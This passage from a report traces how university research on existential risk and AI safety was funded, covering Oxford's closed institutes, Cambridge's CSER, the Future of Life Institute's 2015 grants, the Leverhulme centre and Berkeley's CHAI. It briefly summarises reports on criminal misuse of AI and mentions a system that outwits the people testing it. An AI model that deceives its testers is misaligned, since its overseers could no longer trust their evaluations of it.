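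Most of the others stayed in the field. Sandberg joined a new institute for long-term futures in Stockholm, and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety, co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI systems. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and by 2025 he was at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no formal tie to the university. Ough counts dozens of former staff in AI companies, think tanks and government. Jan Leike, for example, later led OpenAI's work on making AI systems act as their developers intend, then moved to its competitor Anthropic. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

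Shortly after the closure, a more conventional institute seemed able to survive in the same faculty. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had led the Global Priorities Institute since it opened in 2018, and in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* Vivalt announced that she would take leave from her economics post in Toronto to succeed Greaves. The institute's philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good and published in leading journals in their disciplines. Some disagreed with Bostrom. Thorstad worked there while writing his objections to the arithmetic of existential risk. Thornley, who defended public spending on prevention, also worked there. In late 2024 Ough cited the institute as a comparable organisation that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as "more academically legible".

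The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing statement lists its papers, 20 workshops and the universities where its former trainees now work, but gives no reason for the closure. It too depended on external funding: after an earlier grant in February 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it £2.4 million in two grants towards its running costs. Without a stated reason, the closure can't be counted as a second case of a faculty shutting out a donor's institute. The closure does show that publishing in respected journals is not enough to make such an institute permanent.

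Some related work continues at Oxford, including research on AI governance at the Martin School. In September 2024, less than five months after Bostrom's institute closed, the university launched the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in the Faculty of Philosophy. The lab brings philosophers and technologists together and promises "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough thought it sounded much like the old institute, but with entirely new staff and more classical philosophy.

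## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, since 2012

In November 2012, seven years after Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute, three men announced a similar centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The best known was Martin Rees, an astronomer who had given civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Huw Price was the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and Jaan Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had become rich as a co-founder of Skype. Price later wrote in the *New York Times* that he and Tallinn had shared a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, and that Tallinn had said he sometimes thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

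### What the founders asked Cambridge for

CSER's *About us* quotes the founders' aim "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards making sure that humanity has a long-term future. This was a modest request, because a university with thousands of researchers can put ten of them on a new subject without neglecting other subjects. Its officials don't have to believe that extinction is likely to agree that a few researchers should study it.

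The founders also wanted to use some of Cambridge's reputation, "built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", which they needed because the subject sounded like science fiction. Whitehead opens *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* with a takeover by supercomputers and a man-made virus that wipes out life on Earth, and remarks that both could be the plots of Hollywood films. A young virologist might avoid such a subject for fear of looking foolish, but a post at Cambridge makes it a safer choice. A government official is also more likely to accept an invitation from Cambridge than from an unknown charity.

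CSER also relied on the reputations of individuals. Whitehead counts 26 scientists who supported it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The list was good evidence that eminent people considered the subject respectable. But they could give their names without changing what they worked on, so the list didn't show that they saw a way to make progress on the subject.

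The academic case was that one group should study these dangers together. CSER's *Managing extreme technological risks* offers the "hypothesis" that an interdisciplinary centre with close links to technologists and policymakers will find things that separate specialists miss. Rees, for example, has long worried about a single person with a biologist's skills. He told Physics Today (2026) that he does not know how to remove this risk without intrusive surveillance, and that problem concerns lawyers as much as biologists. The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test, because no funder is likely to give the same money to a matching set of separate specialists and compare the results.

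### Three years without a research team

The founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn gave seed money, which paid for lectures, workshops and time to write grant applications. In 2013 CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, agreed to host CSER and help with its administration. CRASSH exists to bring together people from different departments, so it had no degree course for CSER to fit into.

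The Oxford institute lent CSER its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He agreed to spend part of his week on CSER for six to twelve months, and Tallinn's gift paid for part-time staff in Oxford to take over some of his work. The arrangement seems to have lasted longer than planned, since *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study of the centre's influence, dates his Cambridge post from April 2015.

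In January 2013 Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Bostrom applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have let them hire a full team in the spring of 2014. The proposal passed the first two rounds, but the council rejected it at a late stage. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the team was asking for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, also ranked another application highly that autumn but rejected it.

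These two rejections fit the complaint that grant panels are hard on work outside the established disciplines, but most good proposals are rejected too. The European application had four lead researchers and a January deadline, which suggests that it went to the council's Synergy scheme. That scheme funded only about one proposal in thirty that year. The council later gave Bostrom's institute €2 million, so it can't have thought the subject unfit for public money.

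CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. Until then it was mostly a group of well-known people who organised talks and applied for grants. Cambridge supplied its name and some administrative help, but the money for researchers had to come from elsewhere.

### The grants that paid for the work

The centre's money came from private foundations. The first large grant was from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which spends part of the investor John Templeton's fortune and has long paid for research on big questions across science, philosophy and religion. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* justifies the project on the grounds that new technologies might cause catastrophes, and that the level of risk is hard to assess because scientists have paid it little serious attention. A second grant followed, and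 the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes it as building on the success of the first, which it calls a "pilot". In 2023 an American non-profit helped pay for a new director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

| Funder | Purpose | Dates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | October 2015 to September 2018 | $2,744,668 |
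| Templeton World Charity Foundation | A Science of Global Risk | December 2019 to November 2022 | $1,606,435 |
| Future of Life Institute | Support that included a five-year post for the director | Announced July 2023 | $1,000,000 |

The three grants total about $5.4 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford institute in 2018 alone. The first was worth about $915,000 a year and the second about $535,000. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the first grant would have paid for roughly six people and the second for roughly four, with a 14-month gap between the two grants. CSER says it has a full-time team of fourteen, so it must have needed other donors. In early 2020 it was recruiting up to four researchers for posts that depended on a single grant.

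The project titles changed over time. The failed 2013 application proposed a science of existential risk, the 2015 grant was for "extreme technological risk", and the 2019 grant was for "global risk", with pandemics and biodiversity loss among its examples. A funder or university committee can support work on global risk without having an opinion about human extinction. The wider label may also just describe what the staff were studying by then.

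The first grant funded some work that had little to do with catastrophe. The foundation's list of results includes a study of new developments in biological engineering and a review of methods for quantifying existential hazards. It also includes papers on whether historians need narratives to explain the past, and on whether people can predict their own actions while still deciding what to do. A philosophy department might have produced these two papers anyway. Bostrom had warned that new money would drift towards questions that established disciplines already know how to study, and this apparently happened to a little of the grant.

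Adrian Currie, one of the philosophers the grant paid for, made a related complaint in a 2018 paper. He argued that research on existential risk needs a particular kind of creativity, and that most sciences reward researchers in ways that discourage it.

### Asking experts, and a paper on extreme warming

Humanity has never gone extinct, so CSER has no past cases from which to estimate the risk and often relies on expert judgement. Because people in ordinary meetings tend to follow whoever is most senior or most confident, the centre's staff use structured expert elicitation, in which participants make their judgements separately before and after discussing them.

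Bonnie Wintle and colleagues used a version of this in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017). The group collected 70 issues, scored and discussed them, and kept 20 that they thought were new, could affect the whole world and were not yet widely known outside biological engineering. These included gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, engineered organisms that make illegal drugs, and vaccine technologies that scientists could quickly adapt to a new pandemic, which arrived within three years. Only some of the developments on a list of this kind are dangers, and it gives governments some warning of what to watch, but without estimates of how likely each development is.

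*Climate Endgame* (2022), CSER's best-known paper on the environment, examines what could happen if the world warmed by 3°C or more by 2100. Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER and is also one of the field's internal critics, wrote it with ten co-authors, and it was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper cites a study led by Florian Jehn, who later led the 2025 survey of the field. Jehn's team searched the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and found that they mention warming of 3°C or more less often than its probability would justify.

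Most of the paper reviews earlier research on how warming might kill people on a very large scale, through famine, extreme weather, war and disease. Kemp and his co-authors are most concerned about combinations of these. For example, a failed harvest may bring down a weak government, and a civil war may then stop food aid from getting through. Studies that add up the damage from each effect separately will miss such chains of events.

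For the paper, the team also combined climate models with a population forecast to estimate how many people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, under a scenario of high emissions and fast population growth. About 30 million people live in such places today, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and the number could reach two billion by 2070. The team then compared the projected hot areas with the locations of politically fragile states, nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The hot areas would include parts of two nuclear powers and seven of the laboratories.

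None of this shows that climate change will cause human extinction, and the paper does not estimate the probability that it will. It concludes that researchers should investigate the question, proposes a research programme, and calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate researchers already pay too much attention to extreme cases. They pointed out that many studies use scenarios with implausibly high emissions, including the one behind the two billion figure. This is a good reason to treat that figure as an upper estimate, but it doesn't really answer the main complaint. A study can assume too much warming and still cover only crop yields, and not whether hungry countries would go to war.

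In another 2022 paper, published in *Nature*, Lara Mani of CSER and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy argued more directly that a global risk is neglected. They estimated from eruptions recorded in ice cores that there is a one in six chance this century of an eruption large enough to disrupt the climate worldwide. Unlike most estimates in this field, theirs rests on a count of past events. They noted that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars on defence against asteroids, which are far less likely to do comparable damage, but have no similar programme for volcanoes. Such an eruption would be a global disaster, though it would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

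Both papers are among the 24 publications that the Future of Life Institute credits to CSER for 2022. That total is about one sixth of the roughly 150 documents a year that Jehn and colleagues found for the whole field, although their search may have missed some of the 24.

### Two reports on the misuse of AI

In February 2018 CSER and the Oxford institute published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a workshop they organised jointly. It had 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups, according to CRASSH's *CSER releases ground breaking report on dangers of AI*. They asked how AI might help criminals, terrorists and hostile states over the next five years or so.

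"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicts that AI will make existing attacks more common by reducing the labour they require. A fraudster who wants passwords can send the same clumsy email to a million people, or spend a day studying one person and write a message that person will believe. The second method works better, but few victims are worth a day's work. An AI system that can do the studying and the writing makes it practical to use on everyone. The paper also predicts new kinds of attack, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice. It recommends that AI researchers consider possible misuse before they publish, and hold some results back if necessary.

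The University of Cambridge claims that this advice changed what companies do. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of a text-writing system because of concerns about misuse, and the university says the company acted in line with CSER's recommendation. The delay started a wide debate among AI researchers about what to publish. However, OpenAI employees had helped write the report, so the company was partly following its own advice. It released the full system that November.

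CSER published a new report on the subject in June 2026, which the Turkish news agency Anadolu summarised. According to Anadolu's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*, the researchers consider cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger, because AI systems can find weaknesses in software, write malicious code and produce convincing fraudulent emails in many languages. They also warn about faked images and voices, and about AI agents that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, which gives people fewer chances to step in. They think current systems are of limited use for making biological or chemical weapons, but that later ones may need stricter oversight. They ask for rigorous safety tests before companies release a system, more openness from developers, and closer cooperation between governments, but they do not want AI development to stop.

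The 2018 report has held up well, since it anticipated the fraudulent emails and the faked voices. Hardly anyone else had treated the subject at such length in 2018, but by 2026 many others were working on it. Anadolu reports that in the same week the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI systems capable of highly sophisticated attacks on governments and vital services might be only months away. A centre with fourteen staff can add less to a subject once intelligence agencies are working on it. Most of the harms in both reports also fall far short of extinction.

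### How much influence the centre has had

Most of the evidence for CSER's influence comes from the case study Cambridge wrote for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each British university receives. In the 2021 round, a quarter of the score depended on effects outside academia, and Cambridge entered CSER under philosophy. The centre could therefore earn the university money and standing in a way familiar to any department. This also makes the case study promotional, and much of its evidence consists of testimonials from CSER's partners.

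CSER's best-supported claim to influence concerns the British Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, a doctoral student, and her co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal cross-party body with no power to make laws. CSER's researchers then set one up with several politicians and ran its office for the first year. The group's coordinator said that it would not exist without CSER's research. Staff also advised on a bill to make public bodies consider future generations. Lord Bird, one of the group's chairs, introduced it in the House of Lords, but it did not become law because the parliamentary session ended in 2022 before the House of Commons had passed it.

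The case study also partly credits CSER for Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Dasgupta, who chaired CSER, helped organise a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope to include climate change in his speeches. The workshop led to a Vatican report that partly informed the encyclical. But the encyclical appeared before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work. Dasgupta had been a professor at Cambridge for two decades by then, and he would probably have received the same invitation if the centre had never existed.

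CSER has also helped to build its field. By the time of the case study, it had held more than 35 expert workshops and two international conferences and received over 60 visitors. It advised newer organisations and in 2016 helped to launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches AI at Cambridge. Physics Today mentions a later university centre with a similar purpose, the Existential Risk Lab, which the physicist Daniel Holz founded in Chicago.

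### A degree course and faculty posts

In November 2023 Cambridge combined CSER, the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) quotes the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, as saying that the university was rising to the challenge of making sure that technologies do not "exceed and overwhelm human capacities and human needs". She was using the founders' subject to promote the university, whose reputation they had asked to use eleven years earlier. The day after the launch, the British government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks, while it was cutting public spending overall.

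CSER's first students began its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's degree, in October 2025. The University of Cambridge says they receive at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, including six for the dissertation. They learn how researchers study global, catastrophic and existential risk, and what can go wrong when they do it carelessly. CSER wants the course to train future researchers and place well-informed people in government and industry. The university also offers a PhD in the same subject, and both programmes are recruiting for October 2027.

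The degree gives the centre some protection against closure that Oxford's institute never had. Fees are a more dependable income than a three-year grant, provided that enough students apply. If twenty students paid £20,000 each, for example, the £400,000 would cover four people at £100,000 a year, before the university took its share. The degree also has to be taught, which gives Cambridge a reason to replace a lecturer who leaves.

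Some faculty posts have followed. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Charlotte Hammer, who specialises in health security, as assistant professor in global risk and resilience. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists Shahar Avin, who came to CSER as a researcher in September 2015, as an assistant research professor. Lucius Caviola, a co-author of the psychological studies of how people judge extinction, is an assistant professor at the neighbouring Leverhulme centre. These titles suggest a more secure position in the university than a postdoctoral contract, but they don't show who pays the salaries, and a research professorship at Cambridge can depend on grants.

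The director's post has been less stable. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, with five years of funding for the post secured from the Future of Life Institute, but by the summer of 2025 S.M. Amadae was director. She works on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, according to a news item in the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* series.

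CSER also still hires on short contracts. In 2025 its advertisement *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)* offered a job assisting Amadae three days a week, initially for twelve months. The successful candidate would have a chance to practise writing grant applications.

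## Two funding decisions of 2015: the Future of Life Institute's grants and the Leverhulme Trust's AI centre

In 2015, the year CSER hired its first researchers, two funders put larger sums into university research on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, divided about $7 million among 37 teams, most of them in existing university departments. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave £10 million to fund one new centre at Cambridge for ten years.

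### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Max Tegmark, a physicist who had worked with Bostrom on collider safety, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others. In January 2015 they held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Tallinn paid for the event. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference drew prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety and led many of them to take it more seriously.

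FLI also published an open letter. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign it, and about 8,600 people had signed by the end of 2015. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

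The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It never mentions extinction, so even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, was among the signatories. The signatures are good evidence that leading AI researchers accepted safety as a proper subject for research, but they don't show how many of them feared human extinction.

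Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to FLI within days. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Musk was one of CSER's advisers and had been at the conference (CSER, 2015), so he probably needed less persuading than the quotation suggests.

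### How FLI chose 37 projects

FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in a first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described the stakes more bluntly than the letter had, warning that the creation of human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, or up to 1,000 for a research centre. Those who passed this stage submitted a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel then ranked them all.

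The reviewers scored proposals by their expected good per dollar, so a project that would probably fail could still be funded if its success would matter enough. They gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI wanted to fund research that public agencies would reject as too speculative or too far from the mainstream, and it told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for public funding. It also limited overheads to 15 per cent. American universities often charge public agencies more than 50 per cent, so a university could lose money by accepting one of these grants.

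About 300 researchers applied, asking for a total of $105 million, some fifteen times what FLI awarded. This is some evidence that a lack of money had held the subject back. But the first-round proposals were page-long summaries, which are easy to write, and Open Philanthropy's staff, who read them, found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect. Open Philanthropy eventually added $1,186,000, which it calculated was enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. By the panel's judgement, the strongest AI safety proposals in 2015 needed about $7 million in total.

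The supply might have been larger under different rules. FLI told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew before the second round. Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice contributed both to the withdrawals and to the small number of winners working on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that is used in nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

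The choice also depended on who reviewed the proposals. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals that the other reviewers would probably have dropped in the first round. Ten of them passed that round, and four won grants.

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the 37 winners on 1 July, less than six months after Musk's pledge. FLI has given different totals for what they received. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 grants listed in the same report add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The highest figure is close to what Musk and Open Philanthropy together made available, so it may include money that never reached the teams.

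| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3 | $1.85 million |
| Stanford | 5 | $0.77 million |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | $0.40 million |
| Berkeley | 2 | $0.39 million |
| Padua | 1 | $0.28 million |
| 16 other universities and research institutes | 17 | $2.26 million |
| 5 organisations outside universities | 7 | $0.75 million |

*Added up from the list in FLI's annual report. Cambridge won two grants worth $87,000.*

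Most of Oxford's share was a $1.5 million grant to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy, which he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran jointly with Cambridge. The 32 ordinary research projects received an average of about $149,000. The two largest of these grants went to Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of Padua, who were both on FLI's scientific advisory board. This overlap shows how few people there were to advise on the subject, judge proposals and carry them out. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because both were leading AI researchers, and Open Philanthropy's representatives, who attended the final panel meeting, thought the decisions consistently followed the quality of the proposals.

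### What three of the projects did

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, received $342,727 to study how a machine could learn what people want. An existing method, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. But it assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, and people behave differently when they are trying to teach.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff,

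R(s, h, r; θ),

which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *h*, the robot's action *r*, and θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to find out what it is in order to do well.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human working alone would make two staples. The robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 more, and the 92 staples would be worth 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The human therefore does better by giving an informative example than by making the most valuable items, and the robot does better by expecting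 this.

A real person's wishes don't fit into one number, and the game assumes that the human chooses well. Russell's team pointed out in their proposal that a machine should not conclude from our failure to cure cancer that we don't care about it. Owain Evans, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, won $227,212 for algorithms that can work out people's preferences even though people procrastinate and act on impulse.

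Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to work on situations that a system's designers never anticipated. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs will usually call a horse one or the other. Dietterich wanted such a system to detect that something was unfamiliar, act cautiously and ask a person for help, according to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. One resulting paper deals with how much data a program needs before it can reliably recognise a rare pattern. Banks already used similar methods to catch fraud, so a conventional agency might well have paid for this work. The grant may have had more effect through Dietterich's position as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His presidential address at its annual conference in February 2016 was about making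 AI robust.

Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, got $50,000, about a third of the average grant. He proposed that an AI system should act as a human overseer would have chosen if consulted, a middle course between constant supervision and none. But the system may predict the overseer wrongly, or face questions too complex for the overseer to judge. Two years later Christiano helped develop a way to train neural networks on people's comparisons between pairs of results, which companies later used to train chatbots. He had been thinking about the problem before the grant and did the later work at OpenAI, so FLI can't claim much of the credit. Still, one of its smallest grants went to someone whose work turned out to matter a great deal, which is an argument for making many small grants.

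### Whether the grantees changed what they worked on

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after eighteen months. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. FLI's published list also has 43 entries, but these include several working papers and technical reports, one of them from 2013, two years before the grants.

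A count of papers would not show much, because computer science professors publish with or without a grant for AI safety. The reviewers worried most that some researchers had described their existing work as safety research and then carried on as before. They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and would probably not have happened without FLI. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who might have done similar work without the money, and the reviewers suspected the same was true of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

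Daniel Dewey, who made many of these judgements, had low confidence in them because nobody had examined the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Such a review is likely to be generous, so its doubts are more persuasive than its praise.

The small size of the grants may explain part of the problem. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor with several students and other grants is unlikely to change direction for that. FLI also had to pay most of the money as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan and to get university approval for new staff. A small grant did achieve a lot outside a university. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that $49,310 would pay for another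 year of work on her project to forecast the future of AI, with most of the money going to a part-time researcher. She later led large surveys of machine learning researchers, including the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite.

The review came more than a year before the last grants ended in August 2018, so it cannot show how many grantees stayed with the subject. Russell, Evans and Christiano did, but all three had been interested in it before the competition. Researchers such as Dietterich's colleagues in anomaly detection or the specialists in software verification would be a better test, because they had other careers to return to when the money ran out.

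The competition and the letter may have had more influence on public funders than on the grantees. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research in computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. A public agency can keep funding a subject for decades, but adding a sentence to a call for proposals is a much smaller step than creating a programme.

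### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Trust, funded by a soap manufacturer's legacy, supports research in every discipline. In 2015 it held a competition to fund several research centres for ten years each. Cambridge's proposal for an AI centre won, as did others on forensic science, climate change and new materials. Unlike Tallinn, the trust had no particular commitment to preventing extinction, so its decision is better evidence than his support that the subject could win money on ordinary academic terms. CSER's applications to public funders had failed in 2013.

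CSER and its host CRASSH had developed the proposal, but the new centre was independent of both. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) named Huw Price and the machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as the centre's leaders. Bostrom would run a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London, and Russell one at Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) confirms the sum and the four universities. Although FLI and the trust used different methods, they largely supported the same people, with Bostrom and Russell winning money from both within six months.

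The announcement, which *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* reproduces, made its case by quoting Russell, who said that the arrival of machines much more intelligent than humans would be "the biggest event in human history", and Stephen Hawking, who expected it to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But the centre's task was to study the effects of AI "both short and long term", and neither its name nor its task mentioned extinction or risk.

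The centre had practical reasons for its wide remit. No superintelligent system existed to study, but programs were already driving cars and translating languages. In the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), Ghahramani said he was taking part because of this progress, since people needed to understand where it was leading. The wide remit also allowed lawyers, psychologists and literary scholars to contribute.

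Stephen Cave, who became the centre's director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later defended the combination in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that it is a mistake to divide researchers into one camp for present harms and another for distant ones, because the problems are connected. For example, a method that makes a program explain why it refused someone a loan may also help people check a far more powerful system. The argument is convincing for problems such as transparency, but weaker for a danger that appears only when a system can outwit the people testing it, because experience with loan decisions will not reveal that danger.

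The centre's research programme covered both kinds of question. Russell's branch worked on how to give machines human values, and other groups studied trust in AI systems, autonomous weapons and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. In 2019 researchers from Cambridge and Imperial held a contest called the Animal-AI Olympics, which tested computer programs on the kinds of puzzles that psychologists give to crows and apes, such as finding food that has disappeared behind a wall. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal argued that films, advertisements and product designers usually present intelligent machines as white. An interdisciplinary centre makes such projects possible, but neither has much to do with human extinction, so a donor who cared only about extinction would count just part of the £10 million.

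The trust's grant averages £1 million a year, shared among four universities. The centre has since added project grants, including one from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator for joint work with the University of Bonn on fair and sustainable digital technology. These make the centre less dependent on the trust, but they also shift its work towards present harms. Since 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The trust's ten-year grant began in 2016 and ends in about 2026, so the university must soon replace the money or let the centre shrink.

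### Existing departments or a new centre

If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, or about $150,000 at the exchange rate of the time, FLI's $6.7 million would have paid for 45 years of one researcher's work and the trust's £10 million for 100. FLI divided its money among 37 teams on three continents. Most of its grantees already had a university job, and many had an established post, so no faculty had to decide whether AI safety belonged among its subjects. A professor of computer science could take the money, assign a student to the problem and publish at the usual conferences. FLI's grantees did not have to ask for the kind of appointments over which Bostrom's institute at Oxford spent years in conflict with its faculty.

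But professors who can take up a subject without permission can also drop it. When the grants ended in 2018, most grantees could return to their earlier work without losing their jobs. Staff at the Leverhulme centre had more reason to stay with the new subject, because they had ten years to build a reputation in it and colleagues from other disciplines who were working on it too. However, the centre's remit was wide enough that they could stay there without working on extinction.

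The grants seem the better use of money for a technical problem like Russell's, because the experts already worked in computer science departments and needed only time and students. In 2015 there were no comparable departments for studying how governments should regulate powerful AI. FLI seems to have recognised this, since it put more than a fifth of its money into the joint policy centre led by Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But that grant lasted three years at most, and the Oxford institute from which Bostrom ran his half of the centre closed in 2024.

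## Later money for AI safety research in universities

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants ended in 2018. Professors who wanted to keep working on AI safety then relied heavily on one foundation, Open Philanthropy, until governments also began to fund it. Funding has grown enough that the claim of underfunding needs to be rechecked for AI, the risk that now gets the most attention.

### A centre at Berkeley

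In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) lists seven other founding investigators, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. They already had university posts, so Berkeley avoided the disputes over appointments that Oxford had.

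Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal in January 2021 of $11,955,246 over five years. The three grants total $17.7 million, more than twice what all 37 teams shared in 2015.

A five-year grant can support an American doctoral student for the whole degree. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023), one of CHAI's founding investigators, mentioned former students who were by then professors at MIT and Princeton. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, led the work on paperclips and staples and now has his own group working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The foundation had hoped for this, although some of these students might have chosen the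 subject anyway. The centre still depended on external funding, and the 2021 grant was due to run out around the start of 2026.

### Two years of public money in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), whose officials had shown interest after the 2015 open letter, opened its own programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023. The NSF planned to spend $20 million on it over two years, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

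The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered American universities and non-profit research organisations up to $800,000 for three years or $1.5 million for four. Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would stay safe, and test the claim. The NSF ruled out proposals to improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. This was sensible, since Open Philanthropy's reviewers suspected that some of the 2015 grantees had merely relabelled their existing work.

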